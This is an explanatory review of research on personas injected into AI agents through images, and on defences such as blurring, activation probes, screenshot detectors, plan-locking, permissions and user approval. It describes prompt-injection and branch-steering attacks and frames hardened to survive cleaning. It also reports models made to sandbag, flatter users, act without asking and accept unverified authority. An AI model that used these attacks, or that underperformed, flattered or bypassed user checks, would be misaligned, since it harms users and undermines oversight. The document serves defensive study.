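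It is less clear whether the models underperformed deliberately. They scored higher with the untrained frame, so they were capable of doing better, but the researchers did not show that the models had worked out the right answers and withheld them. The researchers also did not report how a frame trained for something else, such as slang, affects the same tests, so some of the drop might be damage that any trained frame would cause.

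A user who delegates work may not care which explanation is right. People often check that a task is finished without checking every result, so they would notice a refusal or gibberish much sooner than a plausible wrong number. Errors also compound. If a task has five steps, each depending on the one before, and an agent gets each step right as often as VL-Rethinker solved the GSM8K problems, it would complete the task correctly about 50% of the time (0.872⁵) with the untrained frame and about 7% (0.592⁵) with the sandbagging frame.

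A real agent might do better than the models in the experiment, which gave one answer to each problem, because it can catch some of its mistakes by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. But the frame might also make its repairs worse. An agent also has to decide what to do next, when to ask the user and when to stop, and set problems don't test how well it makes these decisions.

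### Four steps from picture to harm

For a persona in a picture to do harm through a computer-use agent, four things have to happen:

1. The persona enters through the screen. Researchers have got commands into agents this way, but they tested persona frames only on uploaded pictures. Pasting a compliance frame into a mock screenshot removed most of its effect.
2. The persona survives into the agent's next decision. A planted recommendation has lasted for more than 25 turns of chat, but the published conversations with persona frames stop after two questions.
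3. The persona alters a choice within the user's task. The sandbagging frame comes close, although it altered answers to set problems. Doctored product photos have altered agents' choices, but not by changing the agents' character.
4. The altered choice causes harm. Researchers have checked computers for damage after planting commands, but not after planting personas.

The probability that the whole attack works is the probability that the first step succeeds, multiplied by the probability that each later step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. With four steps that each had a 50% chance, the attack would work about 6% of the time. Nobody can yet estimate the real probability, because the existing studies of separate steps used different models and attacks.

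The second step may be easier with agents that keep files between sessions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* describes a memory file where OpenClaw stores learned facts and its owner's preferences, separate from the files that define its character. An agent with a flattering persona might record there that its owner likes hearing good news, and the note could still influence the agent after the persona is gone. This is a guess, which the paper does not test.

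### Agents with personas in text

The third step has the most evidence, but nearly all of it comes from personas that researchers gave openly as text. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) tested 23 personas on agents running GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. Each persona specified a gender, a race or origin, a religion, or a profession, and all were unrelated to the tasks. They assigned the persona in a short opening exchange and kept the rest of the model's instructions the same. The table gives the largest changes on any of the three models for the six personas based on race or origin.

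| Task | Largest fall in score | Largest rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic card game | 26.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Chores in a simulated house | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Operating-system commands | 2.7 points | 6.3 points |
| Database queries | 2.7 points | 1.0 points |
| Online shopping | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |

The personas made a big difference in the card game and much less elsewhere. The direction of the effect also varied. A "White" persona raised DeepSeek-V3's card-game score by 5.8 points but lowered Qwen3's by 23.8. Some of the change may come from the opening exchange that assigned the persona, and not from the persona itself, because the comparison agents had no such exchange. All six personas lowered GPT-4o-mini's card-game score, as one would expect if the extra conversation distracted it. Agents given an opening exchange that assigned no persona would have been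 a better comparison.

The shopping result is less reassuring than it looks because the test scores whether the agent buys a product that meets the user's requirements. If two products both meet them, a persona could change which one the agent buys without changing the score.

*The Shadow Self* (2026) measured how often agents behaved in misaligned ways when given personas closer to character traits than to demographic descriptions, which don't specify what the agent should want. On one measure, the rate was 17.62% for traits such as risk aversion or public-spiritedness and 21.75% for traits such as risk tolerance or self-interest. The gap between the risk-tolerant and risk-averse personas was 8.75 percentage points. None of the personas included instructions to cause harm, so a mild change of character can affect what an agent does, at least slightly.

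Other results suggest that style is much easier to change than conduct. *AgentHabit* (2026) prompted Google's Gemma 4 31B to change 23 aspects of how it carries out everyday tasks, each time asking for the behaviour it showed least often. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, but the average for all 23 behaviours rose only from 3.6% to 23.0%. The other 22 therefore averaged about 20%, even though the prompt had asked for them directly.

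The task can also matter more than the persona. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) describes an experiment with ten personas and three games that had the same underlying choices but different stories. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in the agents' behaviour as the persona did. These personas described learning styles, so an "evil" persona might have a stronger effect. The paper also concludes that personas carry over to new tasks better when they specify concrete actions instead of abstract traits.

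### Sounding agreeable and giving in

The strongest evidence against a link between persona and conduct comes from *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's "persona injection" method, the researchers themselves assigned a persona by prompting. They told 12 models to be agreeable, then gave them a personality questionnaire and a sycophancy test. In the test, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with an opposing opinion from the user. The model counted as sycophantic if it changed its answer to match the user's opinion.

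The researchers then used each score to predict whether a model had received the persona. The questionnaire's agreeableness score was a strong predictor, with coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 depending on the persona's wording. The sycophancy score had coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32, where zero means no predictive power. A self-control persona similarly changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card task.

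This is good evidence that a model can describe itself as agreeable without giving in to the user, but weaker evidence about a persona that explicitly calls for sycophancy. The link between agreeableness and giving in comes from studies of people, and a model could reasonably be polite while keeping its moral opinion. But *ActTraitBench* (2026) reports a similar gap more broadly, with persona prompts shaping self-reports more closely than decisions in 12 of 14 models.

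Picture frames imitate steering vectors, so steering vectors may be a better comparison for them than prompts. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether such vectors change the decisions of Qwen2.5-7B, a text model from the same family as the model used for many of the frame results. In one game, the model could give another player any part of its $100. Steering toward altruism raised the average gift from $15 to $55, so the vector affected more than the model's wording.

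Steering toward forgiveness made the model's replies sound more forgiving to the judge, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. For example, it talked about rebuilding trust with a player who had betrayed it, then sent that player a small, cautious sum. A judge that reads only the tone of such replies could get the direction of the behaviour wrong, which is a serious problem for predicting an agent's actions from the persona scores of a picture frame.

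Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered an agent running on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Over 50 scenarios, steering toward autonomy cut its questions from an average of 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The steering changed which actions the agent chose, but the tools returned prepared responses, so the agent did not affect a real computer. An agent that asks fewer questions gives its user fewer chances to stop a mistake, even if it breaks no rule.

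Yap tried to steer five traits, including persistence and attitude to risk. The vectors that worked mostly changed how readily the agent acted without asking. The vector for attitude to risk only suppressed the agent's activity, even though it was as good at detecting its trait in the model's activations as the vector for eagerness to use tools. So a vector that detects a trait may not produce the matching behavior.

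Yap found that steering toward autonomy worked when applied while the model was reading its prompt, but had no effect when applied only while it was writing. A picture is already present when the model reads its prompt, which could help an attacker. However, Yap links the result to the model's unusual architecture, and both steering studies required access to the model's internals and did not use pictures.

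### Comparing two laptops

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare two laptops and mentions liking the look of the second. The agent rates how well each one fits the user's needs, giving the first 8 out of 10 and the second 7, so it recommends the first. Now suppose that a picture on the shop's page gives the agent a hidden flattering persona, which adds weight to whatever the user already seems to favour:

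rating = fit + s × (1 if the user seems to favour it, otherwise 0)

Without the persona, *s* is 0 and the first laptop wins by 8 to 7. If the persona raises *s* to 2, the second wins by 9 to 8. In both cases the agent opens the same pages and writes the recommendation the user asked for, so a monitor that looks for forbidden actions would find nothing wrong. The agent would also seem competent, because it would still reject a laptop that fitted the user's needs badly. A partisan persona could similarly affect a choice between two newspapers by adding weight to the one that shares its politics.

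Computed images can change the preferences a model states. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, used them to make open models favour wealth and power. Given two prepared answers to each question, LLaVA chose the power-seeking one 56.0% of the time with an ordinary image and 97.5% with an altered one. On Llama 3.2, the share rose from 43.5% to 89.0%. The researchers also made borders that, when placed around new photos, led both models to prefer critical answers about landscapes, food and people. A user who asked whether a place was worth visiting might then get an unfairly negative answer. But the researchers tested single questions to a chatbot, so these results don't show whether an agent would act to gain power.

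Web agents' choices can also shift without any sign of hijacking. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) changed one listing's picture and description on a page with eight suitable products. An agent running GPT-4.1 chose that listing in 71% of trials, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Most of the effect came from the description, since the agent still chose the listing in 67% of trials when only the text was changed. Another copy of GPT-4.1, told that one of the eight listings was suspect, identified the altered one only 26% of the time. Like the doctored product photos, though, this attack promoted a single item.

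*VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) offers a rough analogy for a partisan persona. It reports that telling an AI search engine the user's party can change how much exposure each party gets in its answers, by more than rewriting a web page does. The party label describes the user, not the assistant, so the result shows only that a political label can influence what a model presents.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give an agent many choices between closely matched products, with either a trained or an untrained frame on the page, and count how often its choice changed. They would need to vary the order of the products and measure the choices separately from the tone of the explanations.

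### Does it matter if the malice is only an act?

The questionnaire studies show that a model can adopt a character in words and still make much the same decisions as before. This supports the view that a persona is harmless until it affects an action. For example, an agent that rants in character but books the correct train does little more than annoy its user.

Some apparent misbehaviour may be a performance for the people testing the model, as the title of *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests. In one experiment, strengthening features linked to sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b raised the model's awareness of being evaluated about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming did. If models misbehave partly to please testers, tests could overstate how badly they would behave in real use. However, this experiment measured awareness of being evaluated,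 not misbehaviour.

An agent that takes a harmful action while playing a villain, such as deleting a file, does the same damage as one acting out of sincere malice. The same network produces both the villain's speech and the agent's commands, so there is no separate actor who can drop the role before the click. The role may not always affect the command, but it would be unwise to rely on the model to keep them apart.

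These views are compatible, since they differ mostly on how often a persona affects actions, which is an empirical question. But treating a persona as "harmless until it affects an action" works badly when the agent's job is to produce text. A flattering or partisan persona can do harm through a recommendation, a summary or an email without changing any of the agent's clicks.

Intent still matters because it affects how a developer fixes the problem. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a test in which an agent can block an emergency call and leave someone to die. The judge is instructed to count this as harmful only if the agent understood what it was doing, and the instructions describe a fatal misunderstanding as "tragic but not murderous". The developer needs to improve the agent's comprehension if it misunderstood, but may need to change its values if it chose to let the person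 die. An injected persona is a different problem, because the agent may behave well once the image is gone.

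## Defences: cleaning the input, watching the model and limiting the agent

Cleaning the input is the simplest defence against a persona injected through an image. A signal computed by the attacker depends on small differences between neighbouring pixels, so a slight blur can destroy it while leaving the photo recognisable. This should return the model to normal, but an attacker can prepare for it.

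### Cleaning pictures and sound

Bissenali and colleagues tested cleaning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mainly with the frame that makes the model help with harmful requests. They trained one version of this frame in the usual way and hardened a second by randomly blurring, compressing or adding noise to the picture throughout training, so the frame had to work despite the damage. To check whether cleaning harms normal use, they asked the model 265 ordinary questions about cleaned pictures.

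A very slight blur weakened the ordinary frame, cutting the score for harmful replies from 0.39 to 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale used in the placement tests, while accuracy on the ordinary questions stayed at 70%. The lightest JPEG compression worked about as well. Compression had also removed most of the effect of the self-interpreting images.

The hardened frame started at 0.57 and still scored 0.37 after a blur twice as strong. Bringing the score down to that of a model under no attack took either a blur three times as strong, which lowered accuracy to 64% (about 16 more mistakes over 265 questions), or very heavy JPEG compression, which lowered it to 60% (about 27 more). Averaged over three models, hardened frames scored slightly higher than ordinary ones (0.42 against 0.39), although on Ministral 3 14B hardening lowered the score from 0.46 to 0.35.

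These figures don't measure how well cleaning removes a persona. The researchers also cleaned evil frames, but published those results only as graphs. Cleaning would probably harm an agent's performance more than a chatbot's, because an agent has to read small labels on almost every screen. Shrinking a picture can also expose the model to hidden text, since Trail of Bits made pictures whose hidden text appears only at a small size.

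According to the paper's abstract, removing a hardened frame reduces accuracy. That is true of blur, noise and compression, but in the paper's tests, trimming a few pixels at random removed most of the frame's effect by moving it off the model's grid. This left accuracy at 68%, which was not a significant drop. For now, a defender who expects picture frames would do better to crop than to blur. This advantage may disappear once attackers train frames to work despite small shifts, and neither method removes readable text.

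The results for sound are similar. Bissenali and colleagues cleaned audio clips that make Qwen2.5-Omni-7B help with harmful requests, and measured how much the cleaning worsened the model's answers to 1,000 questions about recordings.

| Treatment | Enough for ordinary clips | Needed for the hardened clip | Accuracy lost with the stronger treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 160 kbps | 16 kbps | 3.3% |
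| Added noise | 10 dB | 0 dB | 9.2% |
| Removing high frequencies | above 7 kHz | above 2 kHz | 6.4% |

At 0 dB, the noise is as strong as the recording. The treatments that were enough for ordinary clips reduced accuracy by at most 4.3%. Of the treatments that removed the hardened clip, compression reduced accuracy the least, but of those that removed the hardened frame, it reduced accuracy the most. A product that accepts both kinds of input would therefore need a different treatment for each.

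### Watching the model's activations

An activation probe leaves the picture alone and monitors the model's internal state. It measures how far an activation points in the direction of a trait:

score = v̂ · h

Here h is the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to reply, and v̂ is the trait's direction, scaled to a length of 1. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the earlier two-number example, the flattery direction is (1, 0), so the normal activation (1, 4) scores 1 and the steered activation (3, 4) scores 3. If normal scores lie between 0.5 and 1.5, the score of 3 raises an alarm.

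Bissenali and colleagues defined the normal range using pictures with untrained frames, and set it so that 5% of harmless inputs would raise an alarm. They tested each trained frame with 96 new prompts. A probe on the direction used to train the frame raised an alarm on 91% to 100% of prompts, depending on the frame, while probes on random directions typically did so on 6% to 49%. A frame of random noise raised an alarm on at most 7%, so the probe was reacting to the steering and not merely to an unusual border.

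The defender needs access to the model's internals, which a company has for its own model but its customers don't. The defender also has to choose a direction to watch, but the persona directions partly overlap, and a probe on one persona often detected another. The probe on the refusal direction normally separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but with the compliance frame in place it did little better than chance.

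A 5% false alarm rate is also high for everyday use. If one picture in 1,000 carries a trained frame, the probe would raise about 50 false alarms for every real one. It would therefore be better to respond to an alarm by running a second check than by blocking the user. The probe would presumably also react when a user openly asked for Shakespearean English, so the software would need a record of which persona the user wanted.

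A developer could instead correct the activation without waiting for an alarm, by holding its value along the trait's direction fixed. This undid most of the evil frame's effect, but the researchers used it mainly to explain how frames work. They also didn't test frames trained to get past a probe, which an attacker who knew about the probe would probably make.

### Checking the screenshot first

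A company that builds an agent on someone else's closed model can't read the model's activations, but it can inspect each screenshot before the model receives it. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines two quick checks.

The first check looks for pages with unusually little variation in detail. At each pixel, the software measures how sharply the brightness changes, and calls this g. It then computes the variance of g over the whole screenshot:

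variation = average of g² − (average of g)²

The first check flags any screenshot with a variation score below 4,450. A busy page scores high because it has flat areas and sharp edges. Two harmless example images scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. The second check extracts the text from the screenshot, then does so again after inverting the nearly white areas to make faint writing stand out. It then searches for wording that asks the reader to click, follow a link, enter a password or override earlier instructions.

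On 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images, SnapGuard detected an average of 66% of attacks and raised false alarms on 9% of harmless images. GPT-4o, when simply asked to spot attacks, detected 55% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 for SnapGuard. Results varied widely between types of attack.

| Images the detector flagged | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
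| Written instructions from *VPI-Bench*, computer-use version | 81% | 93% |
| Pop-ups | 70% | 84% |
| Computed changes to a whole web page | 53% | 0% |
| Attacks on a shopping site, as separate images | 75% | 4% |
| Attacks on a shopping site, as screenshots | 13% | 0% |
| Harmless separate images | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |

GPT-4o was good at detecting attacks that contained a readable instruction but almost never detected a computed signal. SnapGuard detected some of both but did badly on the shopping-site screenshots, which most closely resemble what an agent would see if a stranger controlled one picture on a page.

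A 14% false alarm rate on ordinary screenshots is also a serious problem for an agent that takes many of them. If false alarms were independent, a task with 20 screenshots would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.86²⁰) of at least one. The real figure would probably be lower because successive screenshots often show the same page, but many harmless tasks would still be interrupted.

SnapGuard looks for signs that someone wants the agent to do something, so it might miss a notice that asks AI assistants to act as enthusiastic salespeople but contains no link, no password request and nothing to click. The variation check might also miss a decorative frame, because a patterned border adds detail to the page.

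Good results against fixed attacks can overstate how well a defence works. Zhang and colleagues, who built the fake sign-in notices, tested attackers who knew which defence they faced. These attackers completed the harmful action in about 92% of cases on average.

### Training the agent to avoid hazards

Developers can also train the agent to recognise traps. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that operates a computer from screenshots alone. They used 2,199 demonstrations of ordinary tasks, 460 in which the agent avoided a hazard and finished the task, and 81 in which it refused. The hazards included pop-ups, imitation websites and instructions in web pages or files. The agent then practised ordinary tasks by trial and error.

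The researchers measured task success on OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks. They measured safety on OS-BLIND, a test in which the user's request is harmless but carrying it out can cause harm.

| Training | Tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
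| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then practice | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The final agent became both safer and more capable, so safety training doesn't have to make an agent less useful. But most of the safety improvement came from just 81 refusals, which makes the result harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that OS-BLIND counts an attack as avoided whether the agent worked around the hazard, refused the task or failed by accident. Users would usually prefer the agent to work around the hazard, but demonstrations of this raised avoidance only to 13.0% without the refusals.

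The agent completed more ordinary tasks than before, so it can't have been refusing everything. But it may have learned to stop whenever something looked risky, and the ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal this because they contain no planted hazards. An agent that stops at every suspicious pop-up is safe, but it isn't much use to someone trying to book a flight.

Training of this kind also gives the agent no reason to resist a persona. The rule for judging an attempt at a task with a hazard is, in words:

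credit = task completed × no hazard triggered

The second factor is 1 if the agent avoided every forbidden event and 0 otherwise. An agent that avoided the pop-up, completed the task and flattered the user throughout would get full credit. A developer could add persona notices as another kind of hazard, but would then need a way to score the agent's manner as well as its clicks. That would bring back the problem of unreliable judges from the experiments with picture frames.

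### What developers report

The system cards that Anthropic releases with new models include success rates for injection attacks. According to VentureBeat, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives these rates separately for different kinds of agent. In a coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

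If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have succeeded 79% of the time within eight attempts. The actual success rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that some test scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt. An attacker who posts one picture online may get only one chance with each user, but can first test many versions on their own copy of the agent. The safeguards helped, but the attacker still succeeded more than half the time.

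Later models did much better on related tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios for browser agents, according to The Decoder. That result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. It also can't be compared directly with the figures for Opus 4.6, because these agents worked in a browser with Anthropic's own software. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

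Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. Anthropic measured this separately from injection, but the tendency is worrying in an agent whose screen may contain false claims of authority.

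These rates are for attempts to hijack an agent, so they don't show how often a persona would get through. Anthropic called injection "far from a solved problem" in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which covers the earlier Opus 4.5. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. If some attacks will always succeed, it makes sense to design the agent so that a fooled model can't do much damage.

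### Fixing the plan before the agent sees the screen

An ordinary agent decides what to do next after every screenshot, so each screenshot could redirect it. A developer can avoid this by having the agent plan the whole task in advance. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes such a plan as "locked in" before the agent encounters any malicious content.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied this idea to agents that operate a screen. They divided the work between two models:

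1. A planner reads the user's request but never sees the screen. It writes a complete program, with branches for the situations it expects.
2. A second model looks at the screen and answers narrow questions from the program, such as whether a cookie notice is visible or where a button is.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It uses the answers to choose between branches, but nothing on the screen can add a step.

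This guarantee, called control-flow integrity, means that the agent carries out only actions in the original plan. An on-screen instruction to email a password has no effect unless the plan already contains that step. The guarantee doesn't depend on the second model recognising the attack, so new wording or a better computed signal can't break it.

The planner has to anticipate many situations. The average program had 213 lines and 40 branches, and about half of its steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, while some small open models performed up to 19% better with it. The scoring can count a task as completed if any one of several attempts succeeds, so a user who runs the agent once might get worse results. Choudhary and colleagues found a larger performance loss on their web tasks.

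An attacker can still mislead the second model. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker makes the program take the wrong branch of its plan. For example, if the plan includes a step for closing a cookie notice, the agent may click on an advertisement that looks like one. The researchers tried checking the second model's answers against the page's code or another model, but they also built attacks that exploit the limits of each check.

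A fixed program also can't guarantee what a click will do. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) proposes that programs call functions that a website provides for software, such as a search or a booking, instead of clicking. A function call has a clearer meaning than a click at a pair of coordinates. However, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that neither browser actions nor the functions behind websites currently give the planner a complete list of actions with known effects.

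A persona in a picture can't reach the planner, so it can't change the plan. But it could reach the second model, which sees the picture, and influence any judgement the plan leaves to that model. In the laptop example, if the plan leaves the ratings to the second model, a flattering persona could still reverse the recommendation even though the program follows its plan exactly.

The design could give some protection against flattery. The planner decides what to tell the second model, and it could leave out that the user liked the look of the second laptop. Without that information, the second model couldn't adjust its ratings to please the user. This wouldn't help against a partisan persona comparing two newspapers, because its bias doesn't depend on what the user prefers.

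*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds a stricter requirement, data-flow integrity, under which any result that depends on untrusted information must stay within what the user authorised. This rules out visiting a malicious site through a permitted branch. But recommending the worse of the two laptops would still satisfy it, because the user asked the agent to recommend one of them.

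### Limiting what the agent may do

Permissions restrict an agent regardless of why it chose an action. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives two examples. One is a fixed rule that the agent may never read, change or run anything its user isn't allowed to. The other labels information as public, internal or confidential, and blocks any action that would move it to a lower level. An agent that had read a confidential email could then summarise it for the user but not post it on a public forum, even if a picture had made the agent malicious.

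Such rules are harder to apply when an agent acts through a screen. Foerster and colleagues compare a function for sending email, which names the recipient and the message, with a click at certain coordinates, which could log the user in or delete a file depending on what is there. The software can check the email function against a rule, but to judge the click it has to interpret the screen, part of which an attacker may control. Rules on files and network connections avoid this problem because the software can enforce them without looking at the screen.

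Permissions could also make a persona less persistent. If OpenClaw's software blocked the agent from editing the files that define its character, an injected persona could not use those files to carry over into the next session. Owners would lose little, since they rarely need an agent to change its character while it is reading a stranger's message.

Permissions limit the worst that a malicious persona could do, but they can do little while the persona stays within the task. A flattering agent, for example, needs no more access than an honest one to recommend the wrong laptop.

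Information can also carry a label for how trustworthy its source is. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* describes Fides, an agent design that tracks both trustworthiness and confidentiality. In principle, the software could warn a user that a recommendation depended on a stranger's picture. On the open web, however, almost every recommendation would carry this warning, and people would soon ignore it.

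### Asking the user first

The last safeguard is to ask the user before the agent does something that is hard to undo, such as paying, sending a message or deleting a file. A user can't usefully approve every click, so the developer has to decide which actions need approval. This is difficult because, again, it can be unclear what a click will do.

The software should enforce these questions instead of leaving them to the model, because a persona that made the agent bolder, as Yap's steering did, might stop it from asking. The approval must also match what the agent then does. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* proposes COBRA, a design in which the software stores a digital fingerprint of a description the user has approved. If the description changes, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the software asks again.

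Asking the user to confirm actions could catch a malicious persona that tries to delete files, because the user would see an action they didn't want. It would be much less effective against a flattering persona. If the agent asks whether to buy the second laptop and explains how well it suits the user, the request looks reasonable. But the agent may have written that explanation under the same persona that led it to choose that laptop. The software could show the price and specifications directly from the shop next to the explanation, so that the user can check it.

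If the user asked only for advice, the agent may never reach an action that needs approval. A second model could make its own recommendation from the written specifications, without the pictures, and the software could tell the user if the two recommendations differ. Foerster and colleagues used an independent model in a similar way to check where the agent was about to click. Using a second model would add cost and wouldn't catch a persona planted in the written text, but it would check the advice itself, which the other safeguards for agents don't.
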